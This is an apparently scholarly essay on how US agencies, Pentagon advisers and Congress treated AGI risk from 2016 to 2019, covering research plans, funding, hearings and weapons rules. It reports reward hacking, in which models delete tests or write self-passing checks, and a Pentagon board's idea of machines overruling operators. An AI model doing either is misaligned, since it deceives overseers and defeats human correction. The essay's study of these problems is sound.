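By 2026 the most prominent international review of AI risks no longer assumed that governments could avoid choosing between acting early and waiting. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review does not recommend specific policies.

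A government can ease the dilemma by preparing part of a response early and leaving the expensive part until there is evidence for it. In the example, suppose that $2 billion of the $10 billion remedy pays for preliminary research, which cuts the remaining work from 15 years to ten. The government spends the other $8 billion only if the warning comes. The average cost is then about $2.1 billion for the sceptic and $3.6 billion for the worried official. For both, that is cheaper than paying for everything now or doing nothing, so they agree again.

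Companies have begun to plan in a similar way. In 2025, twelve published or updated documents on how they will manage risks as their models become more capable, although most such commitments are voluntary. In 2016, the closest thing to a preliminary step was research on managing long-term challenges, which the council left out of its recommendations.

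## Did the US government plan or pay for research on AGI safety?

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a companion to the White House report, called for research on general-purpose AI and on the safety of systems that rewrite their own software. The plan came with no money for either.

The subcommittee that was preparing the White House report requested the plan in June 2016. A task force of officials from research agencies wrote it, with members from DARPA, NASA, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker, who led the National Science Foundation's division of information and intelligent systems, and Jason Matheny, the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies.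 The task force set seven priorities, which it called strategies:

1. Invest in AI research for the long term.
2. Find good ways for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Create shared data and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what workforce AI research needs.

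The plan's items are not listed in order of importance. The task force did not give any agency a research agenda. Agencies would keep to their own missions and budgets, and coordinate so that their combined research fit the plan. Each agency could therefore leave the hardest items to the others.

The task force wanted federal money to go where companies were unlikely to spend. Long-term safety research fits this reasoning well, because a safety method for a machine that does not exist yet earns its inventor nothing but could protect everyone if somebody builds it.

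### General-purpose AI as a research goal

Under the first strategy, the task force described general AI as systems with the "flexibility and versatility of human intelligence" across a broad range of mental abilities, including language, reasoning, creativity and planning. The White House report had required ability across the full range. A system that matched people at most kinds of thinking but not all could therefore fit the task force's description but not the White House report's, although the same council published both documents in the same week.

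The task force expected a general system to carry knowledge from one field to another and to learn from experience and from people. AlphaGo could do little of this. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of the system for a different task, and it trained on as many games of Go as a person could play in hundreds of years.

Both documents put AGI decades away. The report concluded that fears about AGI should therefore have little impact on policy, while the plan called for steady research funding because AGI would take a long effort to achieve. The plan's passage on general-purpose AI mentions no dangers, so an agency that funded only that part of the plan would be trying to bring AGI closer without doing anything to make it safer.

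### Badly written goals and long-term safety

The task force discussed the dangers under the fourth strategy, where it gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. They work in surroundings too complex to test fully, their users vary, and some keep learning after release, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Their goals may also be badly written, a problem the task force called goal misspecification, and so "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer".

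The White House report left out this explanation when it described fears of superintelligence. The task force cited a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems for its list, so officials could worry about badly written goals without believing in superintelligence.

The National Science and Technology Council then called for more investment in five areas. Four of them deal mainly with ordinary systems: explaining decisions, earning users' trust, checking that systems work, and protecting them from attack. The fifth is "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which gets a single paragraph of 93 words. It starts from the possibility that AI systems may eventually make substantial changes to their own software, and lists four research aims:

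- Self-monitoring means that a system checks whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals. The check is only as good as its description of those goals. A monitor that knew only the boat-racing agent's reward would have found nothing wrong with going round in circles.
- Confinement means keeping a system sealed off while people evaluate it, for example on computers with no internet connection. This can fail if the system behaves well during the tests and differently afterwards.
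- Value learning means that a system infers what its users want. People often act against their own wishes, as smokers who want to quit do, so the system cannot simply copy what they do.
- Value frameworks that provably resist self-modification would come with a mathematical proof that the system's values stay the same however it rewrites itself.

A proof is desirable because a small risk in each rewrite adds up over many rewrites. If each new version has a 99 percent chance of keeping the previous version's values, the chance that the original values survive 100 rewrites is only about 37 percent.

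But permanent values are desirable only if they are the right ones, and a proof that the system will never change its goal could make a designer's mistake harder to correct. The task force adopted value learning, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's topics, but not the institute's request for research on systems that do not resist being switched off. It came closest to that when it noted, in discussing trust, that people tend to trust complex systems if they can recover control of them.

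The four aims also apply only to systems that modify themselves, but an AGI that never modified its own software could still pursue a badly written goal.

The task force cited four works on AI safety: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues; a set of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark; an article by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on the rise of concerns about AI; and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. Its citation of the survey shows that the task force knew of research on the most extreme dangers, not just on faulty robots and cars.

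In the third strategy, on ethics, the task force described three ways to make a machine behave ethically: a second program could judge what the main one does, engineers could design the system so that it cannot do harm, or logical rules could forbid certain actions. The task force expected more general systems to need several kinds of ethical judgement, from quick rules to slow reasoning. It also acknowledged that ethical principles are hard to turn into software because they are vague and differ between cultures.

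The White House report had argued that the prospect of an intelligence explosion should not drive policy. In the plan, the same council gave self-improving software, which is how such an explosion would begin, as a reason for research. These positions are compatible because the report's argument allowed for some long-term research, but the plan's recommendations included no way to pay for it.

### What the government spent

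Federal agencies spent roughly $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the National Science and Technology Council did not say how much of that went to safety. The council gave no figure for long-term safety in the plan or in its first update, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019).

Joshua New (2018), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, collected several figures for individual programmes in a letter to officials, but these give only a partial picture. The 2019 update adds some programmes but does not give their budgets.

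| Programme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, core AI research | $122 million a year | Basic AI research |
| DARPA, explainable AI | $75 million, committed in 2017 | AI systems whose decisions people can understand |
| DARPA, AI Next | $2 billion over several years, announced in 2018 | More capable and reliable AI, including common-sense reasoning |
| IARPA, SAILS and TrojAI | Not stated; announced in December 2018 | Protecting AI systems from attack |

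None of these programmes had long-term safety or value alignment as its stated purpose, although some of the work could apply to those problems. If people can understand why a system makes its decisions, they have a better chance of noticing that it is pursuing the wrong goal. TrojAI deals with hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a system, and methods for finding it might also help to find hidden behaviour that arises by accident.

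One rough yardstick is the Future of Life Institute's request that 5 percent of AI funding go to safety and related work, which would be $55 million a year out of $1.1 billion. The institute counted research that makes systems easier to interpret, so DARPA's explainable AI programme would qualify. If DARPA spread the programme's $75 million over four years, that would be about $19 million a year, or a third of the target. Under a narrower definition covering only the plan's four long-term aims, none of the money in the table would clearly count.

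The table is not a complete list of federal grants. A university researcher could have studied value learning with a general grant from the National Science Foundation, and the published totals would not show it. It is therefore impossible to tell from those totals how much, if anything, the government spent on long-term safety between 2016 and 2018. General grants were hard to win. According to the Center for Data Innovation's letter, in 2017 the foundation lacked the money for $174 million of AI proposals that it had rated competitive or highly competitive.

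The government was paying to make AI more general through the AI Next programme, which funded work on common-sense reasoning, one of the main differences between narrow systems and people. The programme also covered reliability and security, so some of its $2 billion may have made AI safer, but it had no separate part on how to control systems more capable than those of the time.

Although the task force had not assigned its four aims to any agency, some private organisations had staff responsible for AGI safety. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a House committee in 2018 that safety was one of OpenAI's three main arms, along with capabilities and policy. The safety arm's task was to develop techniques to ensure that "AGI-level systems" would do what their operators intended. Without a federal total, nobody can compare the government's spending on such work with that of OpenAI or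 private donors.

### The public comments of 2018

In September 2018, the Trump administration asked the public whether to revise the plan. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, issued a *Request for Information* (2018) that gave people a month to suggest strategic aims to add, remove or change.

NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018) lists 46 responses, compared with the 161 that the White House received in 2016. The 2018 list includes OpenAI but not MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute, which had all asked for long-term safety research in 2016.

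NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a summary from the released files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, identifies nine main themes. They include biased data, ethics, the workforce and faster use of AI, but not safety. According to the summary, OpenAI wanted the government to prioritize investment in AI safety research. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted an obligation to shut down any AI system that people could no longer control. The research plan had no power to make such a rule, because it would govern how AI is used. The rule would also be of little use unless researchers could stop a system from preventing its own shutdown, a technical problem they had not solved.

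AAAI (2018) again asked the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, and repeated that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It did not want false perceptions of danger to hold back research, but it also wanted methods to keep systems safe while they learn after release. It thought the usual ways of proving software correct would be of limited use for programs that adapt, and that such systems might have to monitor themselves. This is close to the first of the plan's four long-term aims. AAAI reached it by thinking about ordinary products, which supports the council's claim that people who disagree about superintelligence can want some of the same research.

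*Request for Information Response*, which Ryan Hagemann (2018) wrote for the Niskanen Center, did not discuss AGI. The center wanted a new strategy for removing regulations that slow the use of AI. It also questioned the plan's research on building ethical values into machines, because researchers would first have to settle old arguments about justice. It suggested that the government also study holding operators responsible for specific harms after they happen. That could work well for an unfair loan decision, which a court can correct, but it offers much less protection against an irreversible loss of control.

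The proposal most useful for long-term safety came from the MITRE Corporation, which runs research centres for the government, though it did not mention the subject. According to NSCAI's summary, MITRE wanted the council to turn its strategies into specific outcomes, each with a lead agency. A committee would track progress, and White House officials would check that agencies had budgeted for the work. Somebody would then have been responsible for the four long-term aims. The Software & Information Industry Association, by contrast, said the plan should not mandate research for particular agencies. That would let agencies follow promising ideas, but also ignore a problem that was not any agency's main job.

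### What changed in 2019

The National Science and Technology Council published its update in June 2019 and left both passages on AGI unchanged. The update kept the original wording of all seven strategies, put a box of new material above each, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with companies, universities and allies.

| Subject | 2016 plan | 2019 update |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | A long-term goal, decades away | Same passage, with a new box that says federal research should strive towards it |
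| Goal misspecification | One of four reasons why AI is hard to make safe | Same passage |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | Four research aims for self-modifying systems | Same passage, with a new box that mentions "containment" but not self-improvement |
| Current state of AI | A chapter reporting little progress in general AI | Chapter dropped |
| Responsibility for long-term safety | No agency named | No agency named |

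The AGI passages survived, but this is weak evidence that the new administration cared about them. No commenter had asked the council to remove any of the seven strategies, and keeping the old text was easier than rewriting it. The council warned that some of the original details might be out of date. Despite the advances in transfer learning in 2018, it kept the estimate that AGI was decades away.

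The new boxes are better evidence of what officials cared about in 2019. In the box on safety, the council wrote that people had learned more about how AI can "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". Its examples were inputs designed to fool a system, corrupted training data, and techniques that extract private information from a model. All three are typically the work of an attacker, unlike goal misspecification, which a system's own designers cause.

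One request in the same box would matter for AGI. The council wanted methods for creating, evaluating, deploying and containing AI safely, and said that these methods must keep up with AI's growing capability. It also wanted new ways to test the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". Elsewhere in the update, it called value alignment an open research area. But the programmes it listed as progress on safety and security since 2016 dealt with self-driving vehicles, attacks on AI systems and military ethics, and none addressed the four long-term aims.

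### Reward hacking since 2016

Goal misspecification has since become a practical problem for developers who train AI to write software. They often reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, which is a convenient substitute for the code working properly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes several ways models can earn the reward without doing the job, such as deleting the tests or writing code that recognises particular test inputs.

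In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned during reinforcement learning to write its own testing function, which always reported success. In one setting, 49.8 percent of its responses combined this trick with a wrong solution. The researchers then changed the training method, which suppressed the cheating but kept the improvement in accuracy. They did not have to detect the trick or redesign the reward, which matters because designers cannot list every loophole in advance. But they measured only one kind of cheating, on coding tasks, so the method might not stop a more capable model from finding other loopholes.

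## What did the Pentagon and its advisers say about AGI?

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted scientists to lay the foundations for AGI. Its robots worked well in narrow, orderly settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the military. The office thought a "science base for general machine intelligence" would fix this, and it asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, how close that science was. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) recommended that the office spend only modestly on AGI.

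### The questions and the answers

The scientists heard three days of briefings in June and July 2016. The speakers included Peter Norvig of Google, Lynne Parker, who was co-chairing the task force on the federal research plan, and Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Stuart Russell, well known in the field for his argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI, spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. All the briefings were unclassified and most speakers were academics. Nobody briefed the group on the Pentagon's own development programmes, so the report can't be used to judge secret work.

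The office had asked four questions.

| The Pentagon's question, in short | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that machines need to acquire knowledge in a general way? | Generally no, because progress was still coming one field at a time |
| Can machines reason and plan in large, uncertain, open settings? | In some, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence |
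| Do scientists understand social thinking well enough to build machines that earn trust and represent their users' goals? | No on trust, but "considerable potential" on goals |
| Can people trust AI agents, and verify that they do what people want? | Methods for checking them were immature |

In its last question, the Pentagon asked directly about control. The question came from a January 2015 open letter in which, according to the office, "many leading AI researchers" and other scientists had raised possible pitfalls of AI. JASON answered in two sentences and, in the second, recommended helping AI become a true engineering discipline.

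### Why autonomous weapons were "not even a small step"

JASON's main definition of AGI, taken from Wikipedia, was a machine that can "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". JASON also described AGI as able to sustain long-term goals and intent, which the White House definition had not required.

The US armed forces already had the X-47B, an unmanned jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, and South Korea had the SGR-A1, a robot sentry that could ask a stranger for a password and shoot if the answer was wrong. JASON held that such systems were "not even a small step" towards autonomy in the sense of AGI. "Autonomy" can mean either freedom of will or the ability to follow complicated rules in response to complicated sensor readings, and the sentry has only the second. Johnson and Verdicchio had made much the same point to the White House.

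This account of the sentry is right. But a machine does not need free will to pursue a badly written goal, so this argument, like Johnson and Verdicchio's, does not adequately answer the safety researchers. By the report's reasoning, even a far more capable system that pursued such a goal would count as merely automatic.

### Why the threats seemed "at best uninformed"

JASON said that claims that AI threatens human existence seem "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It gave three reasons. The claims come from predictions about AGI, a small research area whose fame exceeds its achievements. The methods behind the recent AI boom might affect AGI only modestly. And the AI100 panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, had found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind".

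The panel looked ahead only to 2030, so its finding is much narrower than the claim it supports. A person can agree that nothing terrible will happen by then and still want somebody to start work on a problem that may take decades. JASON also offered no survey of computer scientists. Most of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' question about Russell's argument that year thought the problem at least moderately important. This doesn't mean they feared extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with "uninformed". The Pentagon's question had mentioned leading AI researchers, but the report named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was one, as signatories of the open letter.

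The second reason was the most important, but the report contains evidence against it. The boom came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Software could already identify a man playing an accordion in a photograph, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag. JASON saw "no clear, bright line" between the two abilities, and thought that deep learning might manage the second too, given enough data about human behaviour.

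It also described how the networks were improving. Accuracy rises when the network, its training data and the available computing power all grow together. Doubling both the network and the data makes training take four times as long, so hardware limited how far they could grow. The scientists did not consider what would happen if that limit kept rising. The general-purpose models of the 2020s are deep neural networks, and developers got much of their ability by training larger ones on more data. "Only modestly" proved a poor forecast, though few people in 2016 would have strongly disputed it.

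### A modest budget for AGI

JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest" because AGI was not advancing rapidly, and spend more on AI that helps people do their jobs. The department hoped that AI would give it an advantage over rivals with comparable forces through faster decisions, better teamwork between people and machines, and networked weapons, none of which depended on progress in AGI.

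The recommendation was sensible for a buyer of military equipment. It was also fairly welcome for safety reasons, since a large military programme to build AGI could have encouraged other countries to start their own. But it did not distinguish research on building AGI from research on controlling it, and a small budget for the field leaves little money for either.

The scientists also wanted the department to keep experts on staff to track the most rapidly advancing areas of AI. They counted deep learning among these areas, but not AGI. An official who followed the advice would have been watching the right technology, but would not have been told to check whether it was becoming general.

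### Failures that engineers cannot foresee

Some 25 pages after the dismissal, the report discusses whether engineers can rely on deep learning, which worried JASON much more. It listed qualities the Pentagon needs in any system, such as reliability, maintainability and resistance to attack, and judged deep learning weak on them. JASON wrote that the reasons might be "intrinsic" to the technology, because training sets millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the network will behave. It called the network's response to every possible input "unknowable".

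Their example was a network that classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise to a person. The picture still looked like a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

The researchers had calculated which way to change each part of the picture to push the network towards "gibbon". Small changes of this kind add up. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers. Suppose that a network multiplies each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and that somebody changes every number by 0.007. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by 210. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.12. An engineer could therefore run a great many tests with random noise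 and never find the failure.

JASON thought such mistakes might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in military systems. It wanted testers to go beyond checking requirements and look for unexpected weaknesses, and it recommended that the Pentagon support a discipline of AI engineering.

### Does the warning undercut the dismissal?

The report's warning about neural networks can be read as support for its view that AGI was far off. A network that confuses a panda with a gibbon is making a mistake rather than carrying out a plan, and a machine that fails so easily seems unlikely to take over the world. The scientists could also say that they had dismissed claims about human extinction but took safety seriously enough to recommend research on it.

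JASON also suggested a possible remedy, which was to make the neural network one component of a larger system. Other components, built by conventional methods that engineers know how to check, would supervise it. JASON pointed out that AlphaGo already combined neural networks with conventional search, though to improve its play, not for safety.

These are good replies about the machines of 2016, but they do not justify calling the long-term concern uninformed. They strengthen that concern, because engineers who cannot predict what a trained network will do may also fail to notice that its goal is badly written. A supervising component would have the same weakness as Boeing's proposed monitor, because someone must specify in advance what it should forbid.

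The report comes closest to discussing badly written goals when it explains reinforcement learning. JASON described how well this method had worked on Atari video games but did not mention reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out in the same month as the first briefings.

### How people received the report

The headline of Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* went further than the scientists' quoted finding, which concerned only an imminent threat. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that officials read and carefully consider all of the group's recommendations. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who had first drawn attention to the report, said that such studies are "purely advisory" but often influential, and provide a reality check on what is possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute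 agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but thought autonomous weapons were the urgent issue and wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race in them.

### The Defense Science Board on trust

The Defense Science Board, another group of Pentagon advisers, had already published its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in 2016. The study urged the department to adopt autonomous systems faster, partly because adversaries would adopt them too. It mentioned general intelligence mainly to say that there was "no need to solve" that problem in order to build valuable systems for specific purposes. A table in the study listed general-purpose reasoning, judgement and the ability to define goals as capabilities that "may be available long term".

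The Defense Science Board saw trust as the main obstacle, and some of what it wrote on this resembles the work of safety researchers. It said that people must be able to step in and correct or stop a machine, that tests passed before release will not remain sufficient for a machine that keeps learning, and that people and machines need the same goal. In several airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to stay on the approach to the runway while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing and climb.

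But the board treated the warnings of Hawking and others as a problem of public opinion, because they could turn people against harmless military uses of AI. In a chapter on cyberattacks, it said that designers might deliberately let a machine overrule its operator when the machine "believes it knows best" or when its instructions contradict each other. The board considered it "literally correct, but emotionally loaded" to call such a machine "out of control". A safety researcher would be more alarmed, since a system that overrules people whenever it thinks it knows better is the opposite of a corrigible one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* noted that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth.

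### Control of weapons and control of a general system

The Pentagon's binding rules on autonomy covered weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Its purpose was to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The possible causes it listed included human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks.

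The directive distinguished three kinds of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the targets. With a human-supervised one, the machine chooses but a person can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no one to choose targets or supervise it, and the directive allowed the department to develop one after a stricter review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who wrongly said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise every attack.

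In the directive, the Department of Defense required weapons to be robust enough to prevent loss of control "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who hacks into a drone. Researchers who worried about AGI used "loss of control" to mean that nobody would be in control.

Rules for weapons do not solve that problem, because they cover only the decision to use force. An officer can look at a target and approve or refuse the shot. A general system might take thousands of steps in planning supplies, writing software or advising commanders, with no obvious step for a person to review, and it could do great damage without firing anything. A fully autonomous weapon also does not have to be intelligent, as the Korean sentry shows. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were also about human control over the use of force.

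Supervision has limits even for ordinary machines. The Defense Science Board said it was well documented that people cannot suddenly turn from another task, diagnose a complex fault in an automated system and take over. A more capable system would make this harder, because it would act faster and for reasons its supervisor might not follow.

### The intelligence agencies and Congress's researchers

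In February 2018 the director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, presented senators with the intelligence agencies' annual assessment of threats to the country, *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2018). Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* summarises one of Coats's assessments, which listed AI among the technologies that might disrupt jobs and help adversaries build faster and more powerful weapons while regulation lagged behind. These dangers come from people who use AI or are affected by it, rather than from AI that escapes control. According to NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019), the agencies expected in January 2019 that there would be a global race to produce "highly capable, application-specific AI systems", a phrase that describes narrow AI.

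The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018) told Congress that every existing AI system was narrow and that experts generally thought general AI was "many decades" away. This estimate was firmer than the White House's "at least decades", and the report left out the substantial minority of forecasts with earlier dates.

The Congressional Research Service thought analysts' most immediate policy concern might be the lack of an independent body, in the Pentagon or elsewhere in the government, to set and enforce safety standards for AI. Such a body would also have been useful for AGI. The service also found that Congress could not easily track the Pentagon's AI spending. Unclassified spending was just over $600 million in 2016, but the budget had no separate line for AI, and the money was spread across general programmes and larger weapons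 systems, so outsiders could not easily check whether the department had kept its AGI research modest.

In April 2018 the department was still writing its AI strategy, which it expected to release that summer. Its most prominent AI programme was Project Maven, which used image recognition to pick out suspicious activity in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Another advisory group, the Defense Innovation Board, had recommended a central organisation for AI in 2016, but the department had not yet created one. It set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center later in 2018, according to RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*. The centre's job was to spread the use of AI through the armed forces. That year's defence act created a national commission on AI and security.

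### What defence officials heard later

The weapons rules changed little. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive but kept its aim of preventing unintended engagements. AI did, however, rise much higher on the list of national threats. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes a threat assessment that calls AI a defining technology of the century and discusses its use in combat and its economic importance.

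Jim Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might produce a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power between countries, or teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons. He said the race to build it might itself cause a conflict. He also warned that an AGI might "break out of the box" and become an independent actor in the world, and advised the government to prepare plans for a loss of control.

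## What did Congress and state legislatures do about AGI?

Congress held its first hearing devoted entirely to AI on 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the White House published its report. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired it for a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, 2016), the hearing was a broad overview of the field, and its five witnesses included Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

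Accounts of the hearing focus on competition and jobs. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* reported Cruz's warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China, Russia and others. Inverse quoted Senator Bill Nelson of Florida asking what the country would do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared. CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) described members as particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation.

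### The House hearing on general AI

On 26 June 2018, two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held a hearing that dealt with AGI by name. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the charter that staff sent to members beforehand, gives the hearing's purpose as understanding the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general intelligence. Members would also examine research meant to advance AGI and its "game-changing potential and implications". The charter does not mention safety or control.

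Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who opened the hearing, told members that AGI was decades away. She quoted Elon Musk's warnings and asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. The idea sounded far-fetched to her, but she noted that scientists were discussing it. Her constituents were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

Brockman, Tim Persons and Fei-Fei Li testified in person. Persons was the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and research for Congress. Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also worked at Google, spoke for AI4ALL, a non-profit that introduces high school students to AI research. Jaime Carbonell, who had worked on AI for over 40 years and led a language technology institute at Carnegie Mellon University, was ill and sent written testimony.

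| Witness | When AGI might come | Main risks | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Unknown, but perhaps sooner than most people expected | Very rapid change, badly written goals, misuse, an arms race | Measure progress and prepare for international coordination |
| Persons | Decades away, if ever | Lost jobs, inequality, threats to privacy and civil liberties | Encourage data sharing, support standards, try out new rules on a small scale |
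| Li | No date | Bias, inequality, lost jobs | Learn more about AI, fund public research and education |
| Carbonell | No date | Loss of privacy, falling behind China | Fund research agencies and students, consider a national AI centre |

The witnesses and members used different definitions of AGI. Comstock spoke of intelligent behaviour across a range of mental tasks, while Brockman used OpenAI's definition, which was based on economically valuable work. When Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked what kind of work that meant, Brockman gave the examples of starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites. OpenAI therefore seems to have counted physical work as well as office work. Brockman added that the field had not fully agreed on a definition.

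### Could AGI come sooner than expected?

Brockman had come partly to argue that it could. He said that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that data and computing power were quickly becoming less of an obstacle. One OpenAI system had learned from 7,000 books, without the labelled examples that earlier systems needed. Another, OpenAI Five, learned a complicated team video game by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself each day.

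Brockman said the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, and had risen 300,000-fold. At that rate, such a rise takes a little over five years. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, would have given a 12-fold rise over the same period. Brockman expected the trend to last at least another five years, which would multiply the amount by roughly another 145,000. He compared this to a phone battery that lasts a day improving until it lasts 800 years and then, five years later, 100 million years.

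Part of the increase came from running many computers at once, as Brockman acknowledged in written testimony to the House Science Committee. A laboratory has to pay for all of those computers. The growth later slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that training computation had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which would give a thousandfold rise in five years.

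A bigger weakness is that nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need. Brockman accepted this and concluded only that nobody could confidently rule out AGI in the near term.

Even so, this was better evidence than the government's earlier advisers had used. JASON had treated hardware as a limit on neural networks, and Brockman showed that the limit was rising very fast.

Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked both witnesses why Brockman and the GAO disagreed. Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly sceptical that AGI would come quickly. He said the problems were very complex and human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined it. That is a reason for uncertainty more than for a late date, since people who cannot define intelligence are also badly placed to say how far away AGI is. Lipinski was short of time and moved on to jobs. Nobody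 asked either witness for a probability, which would have shown how far apart they were.

Carbonell expected AGI research to revive through gradual improvements rather than one breakthrough. The main example in his testimony was transfer learning, the ability to reuse what a system has learned. A person who can drive a car can soon drive a small truck, but software trained for a car might crash the truck because the camera sits higher and the vehicle brakes and turns differently. According to Carbonell, the AI systems then in use had to be retrained from scratch for each such change.

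Transfer learning was also on the White House's 2016 list of possible signs that AGI was approaching, and OpenAI's system that read 7,000 books was an advance in it. Brockman mentioned the system at the AGI hearing only to show that AI needed less labelled data. No member asked about it, and no one pointed out its connection to the White House list.

In a written answer to Comstock after the hearing, Li cautioned against making AGI the focus of research, because the field had not agreed that the distinction between AI and AGI was necessary or even made sense. AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare. Her concern about priorities was reasonable for a Congress with little time for any kind of AI. But it does not answer Brockman's argument for studying AGI. He argued that the problems of AGI were neglected, while companies already had good commercial reasons to fix problems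 such as bias and privacy.

### Losing control, and other worries

Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the worst-case scenarios. Brockman compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He said the internet's designers had left out security, and people had spent decades trying to repair the damage. AGI might bring equally large changes in much less time. The harm could come from malicious people, unsafe design, or systems that worked as intended but benefited only their owners.

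Brockman was also the only witness to raise the problem of badly written goals in connection with AGI. In his written testimony, he compared what could happen when a system blindly pursues such a goal to the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns. He wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to make an AGI follow its operators' values, and that a military race could pressure governments to use one before anyone had checked that it was safe.

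Of the three witnesses, only Brockman tried to answer Veasey's question about the worst case. Persons wanted people to look at real risks in particular industries and not be carried away by science fiction. Li said her own "doomsday scenario" would be to wake up in 20 years and find that the people who build and lead AI still lacked diversity. Both were sensible concerns about the AI of 2018.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked the most direct questions about control, in writing after the hearing. He asked whether anyone could guarantee to prevent AIs that were "psychopaths", such as Norman. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had trained this program on violent captions and then shown it inkblots, and it described a death where an ordinary system might describe a vase. Carbonell called Norman a publicity stunt. Brockman thought it showed a real risk, that an AI depends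 heavily on its training data, but warned against taking it as a sign that AI might turn psychopathic by itself.

Dunn also asked whether people would create an algorithm that overrides its data. Brockman gave the example of OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which followed its designers' formula, but the formula failed to capture the spirit of the game. He referred Dunn to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. His answer, on page 100 of the printed record, explained the problem more clearly than the White House had in its passage on superintelligence.

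Carbonell also said yes to this question, and thought it would be good. He wrote that the novelist Isaac Asimov "got it right" with his three laws of robotics, which Asimov's fictional robots obey whatever else they learn. Real neural networks can forget earlier lessons when they receive a lot of new data, so Carbonell was working on networks that would keep to fixed rules while they learned. Such a method would be useful, but somebody would still have to write the right rules. In many of Asimov's stories, the three laws lead robots to do something nobody wanted.

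### What the witnesses asked for

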